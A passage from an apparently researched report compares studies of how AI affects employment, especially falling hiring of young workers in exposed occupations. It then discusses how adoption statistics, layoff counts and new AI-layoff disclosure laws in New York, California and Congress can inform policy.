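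Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). There is no comparable gap among older workers. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and 4 percent in the most exposed fifth, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

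The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers in those occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Massenkoff and McCrory also found weaker evidence of reduced hiring in survey data. Base pay barely diverged between more and less exposed occupations, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The study's headline figure has risen from 13 to 16 to 19 percent over successive versions, which exaggerates how fast the gap has grown because only the first two figures adjust for shocks to individual firms. Without that adjustment, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

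Changing the exposure measure makes little difference. Under five alternative measures, including Microsoft's scores from Copilot conversations, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Claude logs to separate occupations where people delegate tasks to AI from those where they work with it. A one-standard-deviation increase in delegation was associated with a 9.8-point larger fall in young workers' employment, while working with AI had no significant association with their employment. This is the team's most direct evidence that AI caused the fall, but it depends on logs that usually don't show the user's occupation.

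### Other explanations for the gap

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and could have reduced hiring in the same occupations that are exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how strongly each occupation had responded to earlier rate changes. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 17.9 percentage points without this control and 17.8 with it. They acknowledge that their measure of rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss effects on office work. But the gap kept growing long after rates peaked.

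Technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and later cutbacks explain little of the gap. It is essentially unchanged when computer occupations are excluded and only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded.

The timing of the decline is a more serious problem. From 2018–19 to mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30 points, 13 of them before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that if the pandemic boom had merely unwound, the decline would have stopped in late 2022, when the gap was back at its 2018–19 level. This is a good answer to the over-hiring explanation, but it is less convincing against a long-running decline with some other cause, because by these figures the relative decline averaged roughly 5 points a year both before and after the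 release.

Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the largest difference. It cuts the gap from 17.9 to 9.1 points, which is only weakly significant, and from 19.3 to 5.9 points in the sample of firms that starts in 2021, where the remaining gap is not significant. The smaller estimates are better if something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is good at the kind of work people learn at university, the control removes part of AI's own effect. The data cannot separate these explanations, partly because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

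Remote work may also have made firms less willing to train beginners. Controlling for remote work leaves a gap of 15 to 17 points in the payroll data. Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much more of the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found a link with AI exposure, so the disagreement seems to come from differences in the data.

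The 19 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for all young Americans, because ADP's customers are not typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where it was not significantly different from zero.

| Gap for young workers, 2022–24 (points) | ADP payrolls | American Community Survey |
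|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources are consistent for the office industries where one would most expect AI to matter. They differ most for schools, hospitals and government. Part of that difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have estimated the effect of AI.

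### Danish workers who use AI

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, measured AI use directly by surveying about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

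Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings and hours had changed since November 2022 for AI users and non-users. Users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, but that difference existed before ChatGPT, so comparing the groups at a single date would have been misleading. The study found no average difference in the changes in earnings or hours and ruled out effects larger than 2 percent (an earlier version of the paper put the limit at 1 percent). Daily users and people who reported saving more than an hour a day did no better or worse than others.

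About 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbot use. Total hours worked at their workplaces changed no differently from hours elsewhere, and the estimates again ruled out effects above 2 percent. Employment of young workers had fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark too, but the decline was not concentrated at workplaces that encouraged AI use.

The researchers could rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point in early-career workers' share of jobs at these workplaces. A fall of that size at every encouraging workplace would lower the overall share by 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), about a quarter of the actual decline of 0.6 points. But early-career workers held only about 8 percent of the jobs, so a third of a point is about 4 percent of their employment, which makes the limit less strict than it sounds.

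AI did change what people worked on. Around 17 percent of users at workplaces with AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 percent of users elsewhere. Users were also more likely to have moved into a new occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few people moved to raise average earnings.

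### What a comparison of adopters can miss

The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents became common at work. They would not include effects that took more than two years to appear or that required better models.

The comparison of workers also leaves out people who were not hired. Everyone in the survey had a job in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so a graduate who had been looking for such a job since 2023 could not be counted as either a user or a non-user. The comparison of workplaces is better in this respect, because the official records cover everyone a workplace hires, whether or not they answered the survey.

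Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can miss a fall in hiring if firms cut back before they adopt AI. Suppose firms in both groups each hired ten graduates a year, then cut that to eight because they expected AI to take over junior work soon. Graduate hiring has fallen by 20 percent because of AI, yet the difference between the two groups is zero. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that anticipation would bias their estimates towards zero, and mention hiring freezes unrelated to adoption as a possible cause of the Danish decline.

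Competition between firms can also hide AI's effect on employment. If a company uses AI to win customers from a rival and hires some of the rival's staff, the adopter grows while total employment may fall. Comparing adopters with other firms misses the part of an effect that reaches everyone, which economists call the "missing intercept". Humlum and Vestergaard think it is small. In their model, adopters affect other firms only if the adopters' own employment or pay changes, and 99.5 percent of non-users said that AI had not affected their earnings. Neither argument covers anticipation, and the survey could not ask people without jobs.

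### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracked how the mix of occupations across the American labour market changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations at greatest risk should have fewer workers. The lab found a broadly stable labour market, as its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

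Such a test can detect mass displacement but would probably miss the decline in the payroll data. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. An 11 percent fall in employment among those exposed young workers is therefore at most 0.6 percent of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11), spread over many occupations. If firms hire experienced programmers instead of beginners, the number of programmers stays the same, so the mix of occupations does not change.

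### Household surveys, graduates and usage logs

Studies can disagree even when they add exposure scores to the same employment data, from the Current Population Survey. The Economic Innovation Group (2025), a think tank, found that unemployment was rising among the most exposed workers, but faster among the least exposed. Dominski and Lee (2025) used newer AI models, including GPT-4o, to rate the tasks, and let the scores change as AI improved. According to Goldschlag's summary, they found that exposure was linked to lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. The two studies also differ in other ways, so it is not certain that the scores explain the disagreement.

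Sorting people by occupation also leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because they have no occupation. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, avoids this problem by measuring exposure by college major. New graduates in the most exposed majors had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. These results support the payroll evidence on hiring. They may also explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw little change in pay. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop lowers the average earnings of computer science graduates, but not the average pay of programmers.

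Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, combined exposure scores with a measure of adoption from Lightcast, a company that analyses job advertisements. Since the arrival of large language models, job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for workers with high exposure and adoption than for others. This again suggests that hiring has slowed, but it does not show the cause.

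Studies based on usage logs can find nearly the opposite of what the payroll study found. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used Claude logs to classify 321 occupations and followed them from 2015 to 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment company Apollo Global Management, interpret the result as firms keeping the gains from AI. A study of whole occupations could easily miss a fall in employment limited to young workers. The wage result needs confirmation with other measures because Yin and Ogut showed that estimates based on Claude logs can change a lot with the channel and the release.

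### Why these findings can all be correct

| Study | AI measure | Who is compared | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Exposure score | Americans aged 22–25, by occupation | Data to June 2026 | Employment 19% below the pace of less exposed jobs |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | Exposure of college major | New American graduates | Published September 2026 | Employment 5 points lower, earnings 13% lower |
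| Humlum and Vestergaard | Reported use and employer policy | Danish workers and workplaces in 11 occupations | Data to December 2024 | No effect on pay or hours above 2% |
| Edlich and Slok | Claude logs | American occupations, all ages | Data to 2025 | No employment effect, slower wage growth |
| Budget Lab at Yale | Change in the mix of occupations, risk of automation | American workforce | Analysis of October 2026 | No clear effect |

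In a hypothetical occupation with 1,000 workers, 80 are aged 22 to 25. Firms with and without AI both cut junior hiring, and the number of young workers falls to 64. Everyone else keeps their job and their pay. A study of young workers would find a 20 percent fall in employment, a comparison of AI users with non-users would find no effect, and a study of the whole occupation would find a 1.6 percent decline.

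The difference between exposure and use probably matters more here than the dates or the countries. The American gap already averaged 13 points in 2024, when the Danish data end. Danish workers use AI about as much as Americans do, and their employers can hire and fire about as easily. Young workers in exposed occupations lost ground in Denmark too, and Humlum and Vestergaard found that this happened whether or not employers had encouraged them to use AI.

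The decline in young workers' jobs may therefore reflect firms hiring fewer beginners because of what they expect AI to do, or something else affecting exposed occupations. Some American evidence supports a link with actual use. In the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of the labour force, employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19 percent, and the fall was smallest in the states with the least use. This is weak evidence, however, because states with heavy Claude use may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

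### How misclassified adopters change an estimate

Errors in the AI measure could also produce some of the disagreement. Suppose 500 firms use AI and 500 do not, and half of each group is in growing markets and half in shrinking ones. Without AI, employment rises by 10 percent in growing markets and falls by 10 percent in shrinking ones. The true effect of AI is to lower employment growth by 4 percentage points, to 6 percent in growing markets and −14 percent in shrinking ones. Now suppose a survey asks firms whether they use AI, and 100 firms in each group answer incorrectly.

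| Firms that answer wrongly | Employment change, reported users | Employment change, reported non-users | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0% | 0.0% | −4.0 points |
| 100 typical firms in each group | −3.2% | −0.8% | −2.4 points |
| 100 growing users and 100 shrinking non-users | −7.2% | +3.2% | −10.4 points |
| 100 shrinking users and 100 growing non-users | +0.8% | −4.8% | +5.6 points |

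When the errors are unrelated to growth, each group contains some firms that belong in the other, and the difference between them shrinks:

**estimated effect = true effect × (share of real users among reported users − share of real users among reported non-users)**

Here that is −4 × (0.8 − 0.2), or −2.4 points.

The other two cases have the same number of wrong answers, but the errors are related to how the firms are doing. The estimate becomes too large if managers of shrinking firms blame AI for job cuts that had other causes, while managers of growing firms overlook the AI their staff use. The estimate changes sign if growing firms try to impress investors by falsely claiming to use AI, while firms that have replaced staff with AI don't report it. A larger survey would not correct either error.

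Exposure scores raise the same problem when researchers treat them as a measure of use. According to Bick and colleagues, a widely used score explains only about 8 percent of the variation in whether an individual worker uses AI. The errors are also unlikely to be random, because exposed occupations employ more graduates. If graduates' prospects worsened for another reason, a comparison based on exposure will exaggerate AI's effect.

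The Danish comparison of workplaces is more likely to understate an effect, because many workers use chatbots without their employer's encouragement. Where employers had taken no initiative, 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work, compared with 76 percent where employers encouraged use but provided neither tools nor training. If going from no users to all users reduced a workplace's employment by 5 percent, this 35-point difference would reduce employment at the encouraging workplaces by only about 1.75 percent relative to those without any initiative, which is too small for the study to rule out. Where employers also provided tools and training, 93 percent of workers had used a chatbot, and the same effect would produce a difference of 2.6 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable effect there either, which makes a large hidden effect less likely, at least up to the end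 of 2024.

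## What policy can rest on these statistics

How accurate a statistic has to be depends on what a government does with it. If a survey overstates AI adoption by five percentage points, ministers may announce that they have reached a target a year before they actually do. The same error could harm workers and firms for decades if it leads ministers to redesign unemployment insurance for job losses that never come.

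| Policy | Measure that fits best | What an error does |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption target | Firm survey whose questions stay the same | The government claims success too early or subsidises the wrong technology |
| Retraining for particular occupations | Exposure scores for a shortlist, then records of hiring and job losses | Money goes to people who do not need it |
| Early warning of job losses | Payroll or unemployment insurance records by age and occupation | False alarms, or help that comes too late |
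| Lasting changes to tax or social insurance | Several years of data on employment, wages and profits | The wrong people pay, or go without support, for years |

### Adoption targets and national rankings

The EU wants 75 percent of its enterprises to use AI, cloud computing or data analytics by 2030. In 2025, 63.2 percent used at least one of the three. The European Commission's *2026 State Digital Decade package* (2026) puts the separate figures at 46.7 percent for cloud computing, 39.9 percent for data analytics and nearly 20 percent for AI. More than two thirds of the firms that count towards the target therefore do not use AI.

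The World Economic Forum (2024), however, took the target to mean 75 percent for AI alone, and EU officials also track AI and cloud computing separately, each against the same 75 percent.

| Reading of the target | 2025 | Projected for 2030 | Projected to reach 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three technologies | 63.2% | 71.5% | 2033 |
| Cloud computing alone | 46.7% | 60.6% | 2040 at the earliest |
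| AI alone | 20.0% | 54.3% | 2035 at the earliest |

In 2030 the EU could thus come within four points of its target or miss it by more than twenty, even if the same firms used the same software. It could also reach the target without any more firms adopting AI, if another 11.8 percent of firms took up cloud computing or data analytics. The result also depends on how cloud computing is defined, because the 46.7 percent figure excludes firms that buy only basic services. About 53 percent of firms pay for some kind of cloud service.

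The projections are much less reliable than the current figures. In 2024 the World Economic Forum reported that, at the then-current growth rate, only 17 percent of European companies would use AI by 2030. The share passed that level in 2025. The projection of 71.5 percent for the combined target assumes AI will spread as fast as cloud computing did, so it may also prove too low if AI keeps spreading faster.

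A repeated firm survey is good enough to track a target like this, but the target gives little information about jobs. Eurostat counts each firm once, so a government can raise the figure by persuading thousands of small firms to use AI lightly. Firms' answers about obstacles are more useful than the headline rate for deciding how to help them. Among EU firms that had considered AI but not adopted it, 71 percent said they lacked the expertise and 53 percent were unsure of the legal consequences. Training and legal advice may therefore help them more than a software subsidy.

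National rankings are also weak evidence because a country's place depends on other countries' data. The IFR ranked China third in the world for robot density in November 2024, but 22nd in April 2026, after correcting the Chinese workforce figure. For the seventeen months in between, a German minister who wanted subsidies for robots could have cited the ranking as proof that Germany had fallen behind. The revised figures put China's density in 2023 at about a third of Germany's. China's share of the world's new robots would have been more reliable evidence for the minister, because the revision didn't change it.

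### Retraining money

A government that targets funding by occupation has to rank occupations, and a wrong ranking sends money to the wrong ones. Yin and Ogut imagine a $10 billion retraining fund for the occupations most exposed to AI. If the government ranks occupations by their use of an AI platform, 39 percent of the fund, or $3.9 billion, goes to occupations that a workforce-weighted ranking does not identify as exposed. That would pay for 390,000 training places at $10,000 each.

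Some of this money might still be well spent, because the workforce-weighted ranking ignores real differences in adoption and may also be wrong. The $3.9 billion measures how far two defensible rankings disagree, and only later job losses could show which was more accurate.

A ranking based on conversations can still leave out the people the fund is meant for. Yin and Ogut find that who uses the platform is related to pay and education, and warn that an occupation may be rare in the logs because its workers lack access to AI or because AI has displaced them.

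A government could reduce the risk by calculating the allocation under several rankings and starting with the occupations selected under every ranking. It could then check whether hiring has fallen or unemployment has risen in those occupations. It could instead offer retraining to anyone who has lost a job, whatever the occupation. This needs no ranking, but the help comes only after the job is lost.

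### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The most obvious figure to use for early warning is the number of layoffs that companies blame on AI. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 142,393 such job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

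AI accounted for 21 percent of the cuts that Challenger recorded in 2026. That percentage implies a total of about 680,000 cuts, while American employers normally eliminate around 27 million jobs in eleven months. Challenger's count therefore covers a small and unusual selection of job losses.

The AI layoffs recorded in 2026 come to about 13,000 a month, far below the average of 125,000 a month implied by Goldman's forecast of 15 million displaced workers over ten years. Displacement may be only beginning, or most of it may go unrecorded, and the layoff count is not enough to tell which.

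Companies choose which reason to give for their job cuts. Executives may prefer to mention AI because it sounds better to investors than falling sales, or avoid mentioning it for fear of a public backlash. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said that AI was "back in a big way in November after three quiet months". Companies are unlikely to have stopped replacing people with AI for three months and then started again. Such swings probably reflect the timing of a few large announcements and how executives explained them.

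Layoff counts also miss jobs that companies never fill. If a bank that used to hire 100 graduates a year hires 60 because AI does some of their work, nobody is laid off. A government that relied on layoff counts could therefore miss the fall in hiring of young workers, the main effect economists have found so far.

### Laws that make employers report

Lawmakers have begun to require employers to disclose AI-related job cuts. Most of the rules build on the WARN system, under which large employers must give notice of mass layoffs.

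| Rule | What employers report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notice | Whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed | In use since March 2025 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly report on AI's effect on hiring and business practices | Passed in June, unsigned in early September |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether job cuts are connected to AI or other new technology | In force since October |
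| California SB 951 | Jobs and functions that AI replaces in a mass layoff | Signed on 30 September, in force from July 2027 |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly layoffs, hires, unfilled positions and retraining due to AI | Introduced in both houses of Congress, not passed |

Businesses with more than 50 employees would file New York's yearly reports, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) describes the campaign for the governor's signature. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, sponsor the federal bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

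These rules set different tests for the cause of a layoff. Suppose a company cuts 100 jobs, 30 because AI now does the work, 50 because sales have fallen and 20 to free up money for computing. In New York it should tick the box, because automation contributed. In California it has to report the 30 jobs only if AI caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces, does not define "substantial", so the company's lawyers could argue for reporting none. The 20 jobs cut to pay for computing do not seem to count, since the California law covers only technology that replaces or automates positions. The federal bill also uses "substantially", according to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*.

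New York's experience suggests that companies may not report AI's role in layoffs even when the test for reporting it is loose. More than 160 companies filed layoff notices in roughly the first year, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that none of them ticked the box for AI. The National Law Review says that either AI is not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or businesses are not reporting it. If AI had contributed to layoffs at just one in fifty of these companies and all of them had answered truthfully, the chance of no ticks would be about 4 percent, so either AI's role was very small or some companies left it out. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether answering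 is mandatory.

California's notices will be more detailed. Employers will have to list the number of affected jobs, their occupations, the functions AI will take over and the type of AI system. The state will publish a summary every quarter. Unions sponsored the law, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

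But the law covers only sites that have employed at least 75 people in the past year, and a mass layoff means at least 50 people within 30 days. A company that dismisses 40 people every second month for a year would cut 240 jobs without filing a notice. Even when a notice is due, it comes only 60 days before the layoffs.

Earlier drafts of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would also have required employers to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Legislators replaced that requirement with a single report on AI and hiring, due by January 2028. The dropped requirement would not have applied to the bank, because the bank still hires 60 graduates.

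The federal bill covers unfilled positions, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. This would help count existing posts that a company leaves empty. It would help less with jobs that a company never planned, because managers don't record whom they would have hired without AI.

### Proposals for better statistics

Employers' explanations for changes in employment will probably become less useful over time. Goldschlag points out that a firm that adopts AI also reorganises its work and makes other investments, so after a few years its managers can no longer tell which change affected employment. He considers asking employers for these explanations useful during the transition but not permanently. California will start asking in 2027, when many companies will have used AI for several years.

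Goldschlag's most valuable proposal is to link existing records. The Census Bureau holds millions of employment records from the states' unemployment insurance systems, but these lack workers' occupations. He suggests taking occupations from tax returns or having employers report them, as Washington state does. The Bureau could then link the records to firms' answers about AI in the BTOS and the larger Annual Business Survey.

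Economists could use the linked data to compare hiring of young programmers at firms that use AI and firms that do not, without relying on exposure scores. The data would show reduced hiring as well as layoffs, and managers would not have to identify the cause. The published figures would be about nine months old, although Goldschlag thinks a national directory of new hires, to which employers must report within 20 days, could make them available sooner. Like the Danish study, this comparison could still miss firms that cut hiring before they adopt AI.

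Goldschlag also wants detailed questions about AI every year. The Annual Business Survey has asked about AI only in some years, and its answers are about two years old when published. The BTOS is faster, but about 28 percent of its state-level figures are missing because of confidentiality rules, so a state tracking its own labour market may find no figure for AI use.

Asking questions more often helps only if the answers remain comparable. When an agency changes a question, it can ask a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one. With the 20,000 firms that answer one round of the BTOS, this split would have measured the seven-point jump of November 2025 to within about one point, or somewhat less precisely after weighting. Several rounds would show how the effect differs between industries, so researchers could join the old and new series properly.

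AI companies could supply much of what surveys lack. Goldschlag proposes that they share information about their business customers with statistical agencies, which would match it to official records under strict privacy rules. The agencies know how many people each customer employs and which firms are not customers, so the match would provide the denominator that usage logs lack. Ron Jarmin, then deputy director of the Census Bureau, called more broadly in 2019 for closer cooperation between private, academic and government data providers. Goldschlag's proposal would require several AI companies to take part, and it would still miss employees' personal accounts.

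### Waiting for better data or acting early

The case for gathering data first is that governments do not yet know which workers need help. "Good policy starts with good data," Senator Mark Warner said in his office's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). A government that acts on a poor ranking of who needs help can misdirect billions, and a programme is hard to close once it has staff and beneficiaries.

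The case for acting early is that the data may not show in time how AI is affecting jobs. Economists still disagree about why young Americans are losing ground in occupations exposed to AI, and a training system takes years to build. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviews six bills in Congress and asks whether their pilots and grants could expand quickly enough if AI's effects came faster than those of earlier technologies. It also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, which several of the data-gathering plans depend on.

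A simple calculation shows when acting early makes sense. Let p be the probability of large job losses, L the harm that a programme would prevent if they happened, and C its cost. The government should act if:

**p × L > C**

If the programme costs $10 billion and would prevent $40 billion of harm, it is worthwhile when the probability of large job losses is above 25 percent. Suppose the government instead spends $1 billion on preparation and the other $9 billion only if the losses occur. The threshold then falls to about 3 percent. People who disagree widely about AI could agree on this staged programme, since few of them would put the probability below 3 percent.

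The flaws in adoption statistics favour policies that expand automatically when people lose work. GovAI recommends strengthening unemployment insurance and designing policies that governments can adjust as the effects of AI become clearer. Unemployment insurance pays people whether they lost their job to AI, a recession or a foreign competitor, so nobody has to identify the cause. If AI displaces few people, the insurance costs little extra.

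Employment data should trigger such a policy. A programme that started when the BTOS adoption rate passed 15 percent would have started in November 2025 because the Census Bureau changed a question. People generally qualify for unemployment insurance only after they have worked, so graduates who cannot find a first job, the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest, would get nothing. Support for first jobs could expand when employment among recent graduates falls, again without requiring proof that AI was responsible.

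Governments have more reason to wait before making lasting changes to taxes and social insurance. If a government set a permanent levy to support the 9 percent of workers that Goldman expects AI to displace, and the true figure were 3 percent, it would collect three times as much as it needed. A levy on AI would also need a definition that works for decades. A tax on each industrial robot would miss conveyors and automated warehouses, and a tax on tokens would rise whenever models produced longer reasoning. A tax on profits would not require a definition of AI, and its revenue would rise if the gains went to companies instead of their workers.
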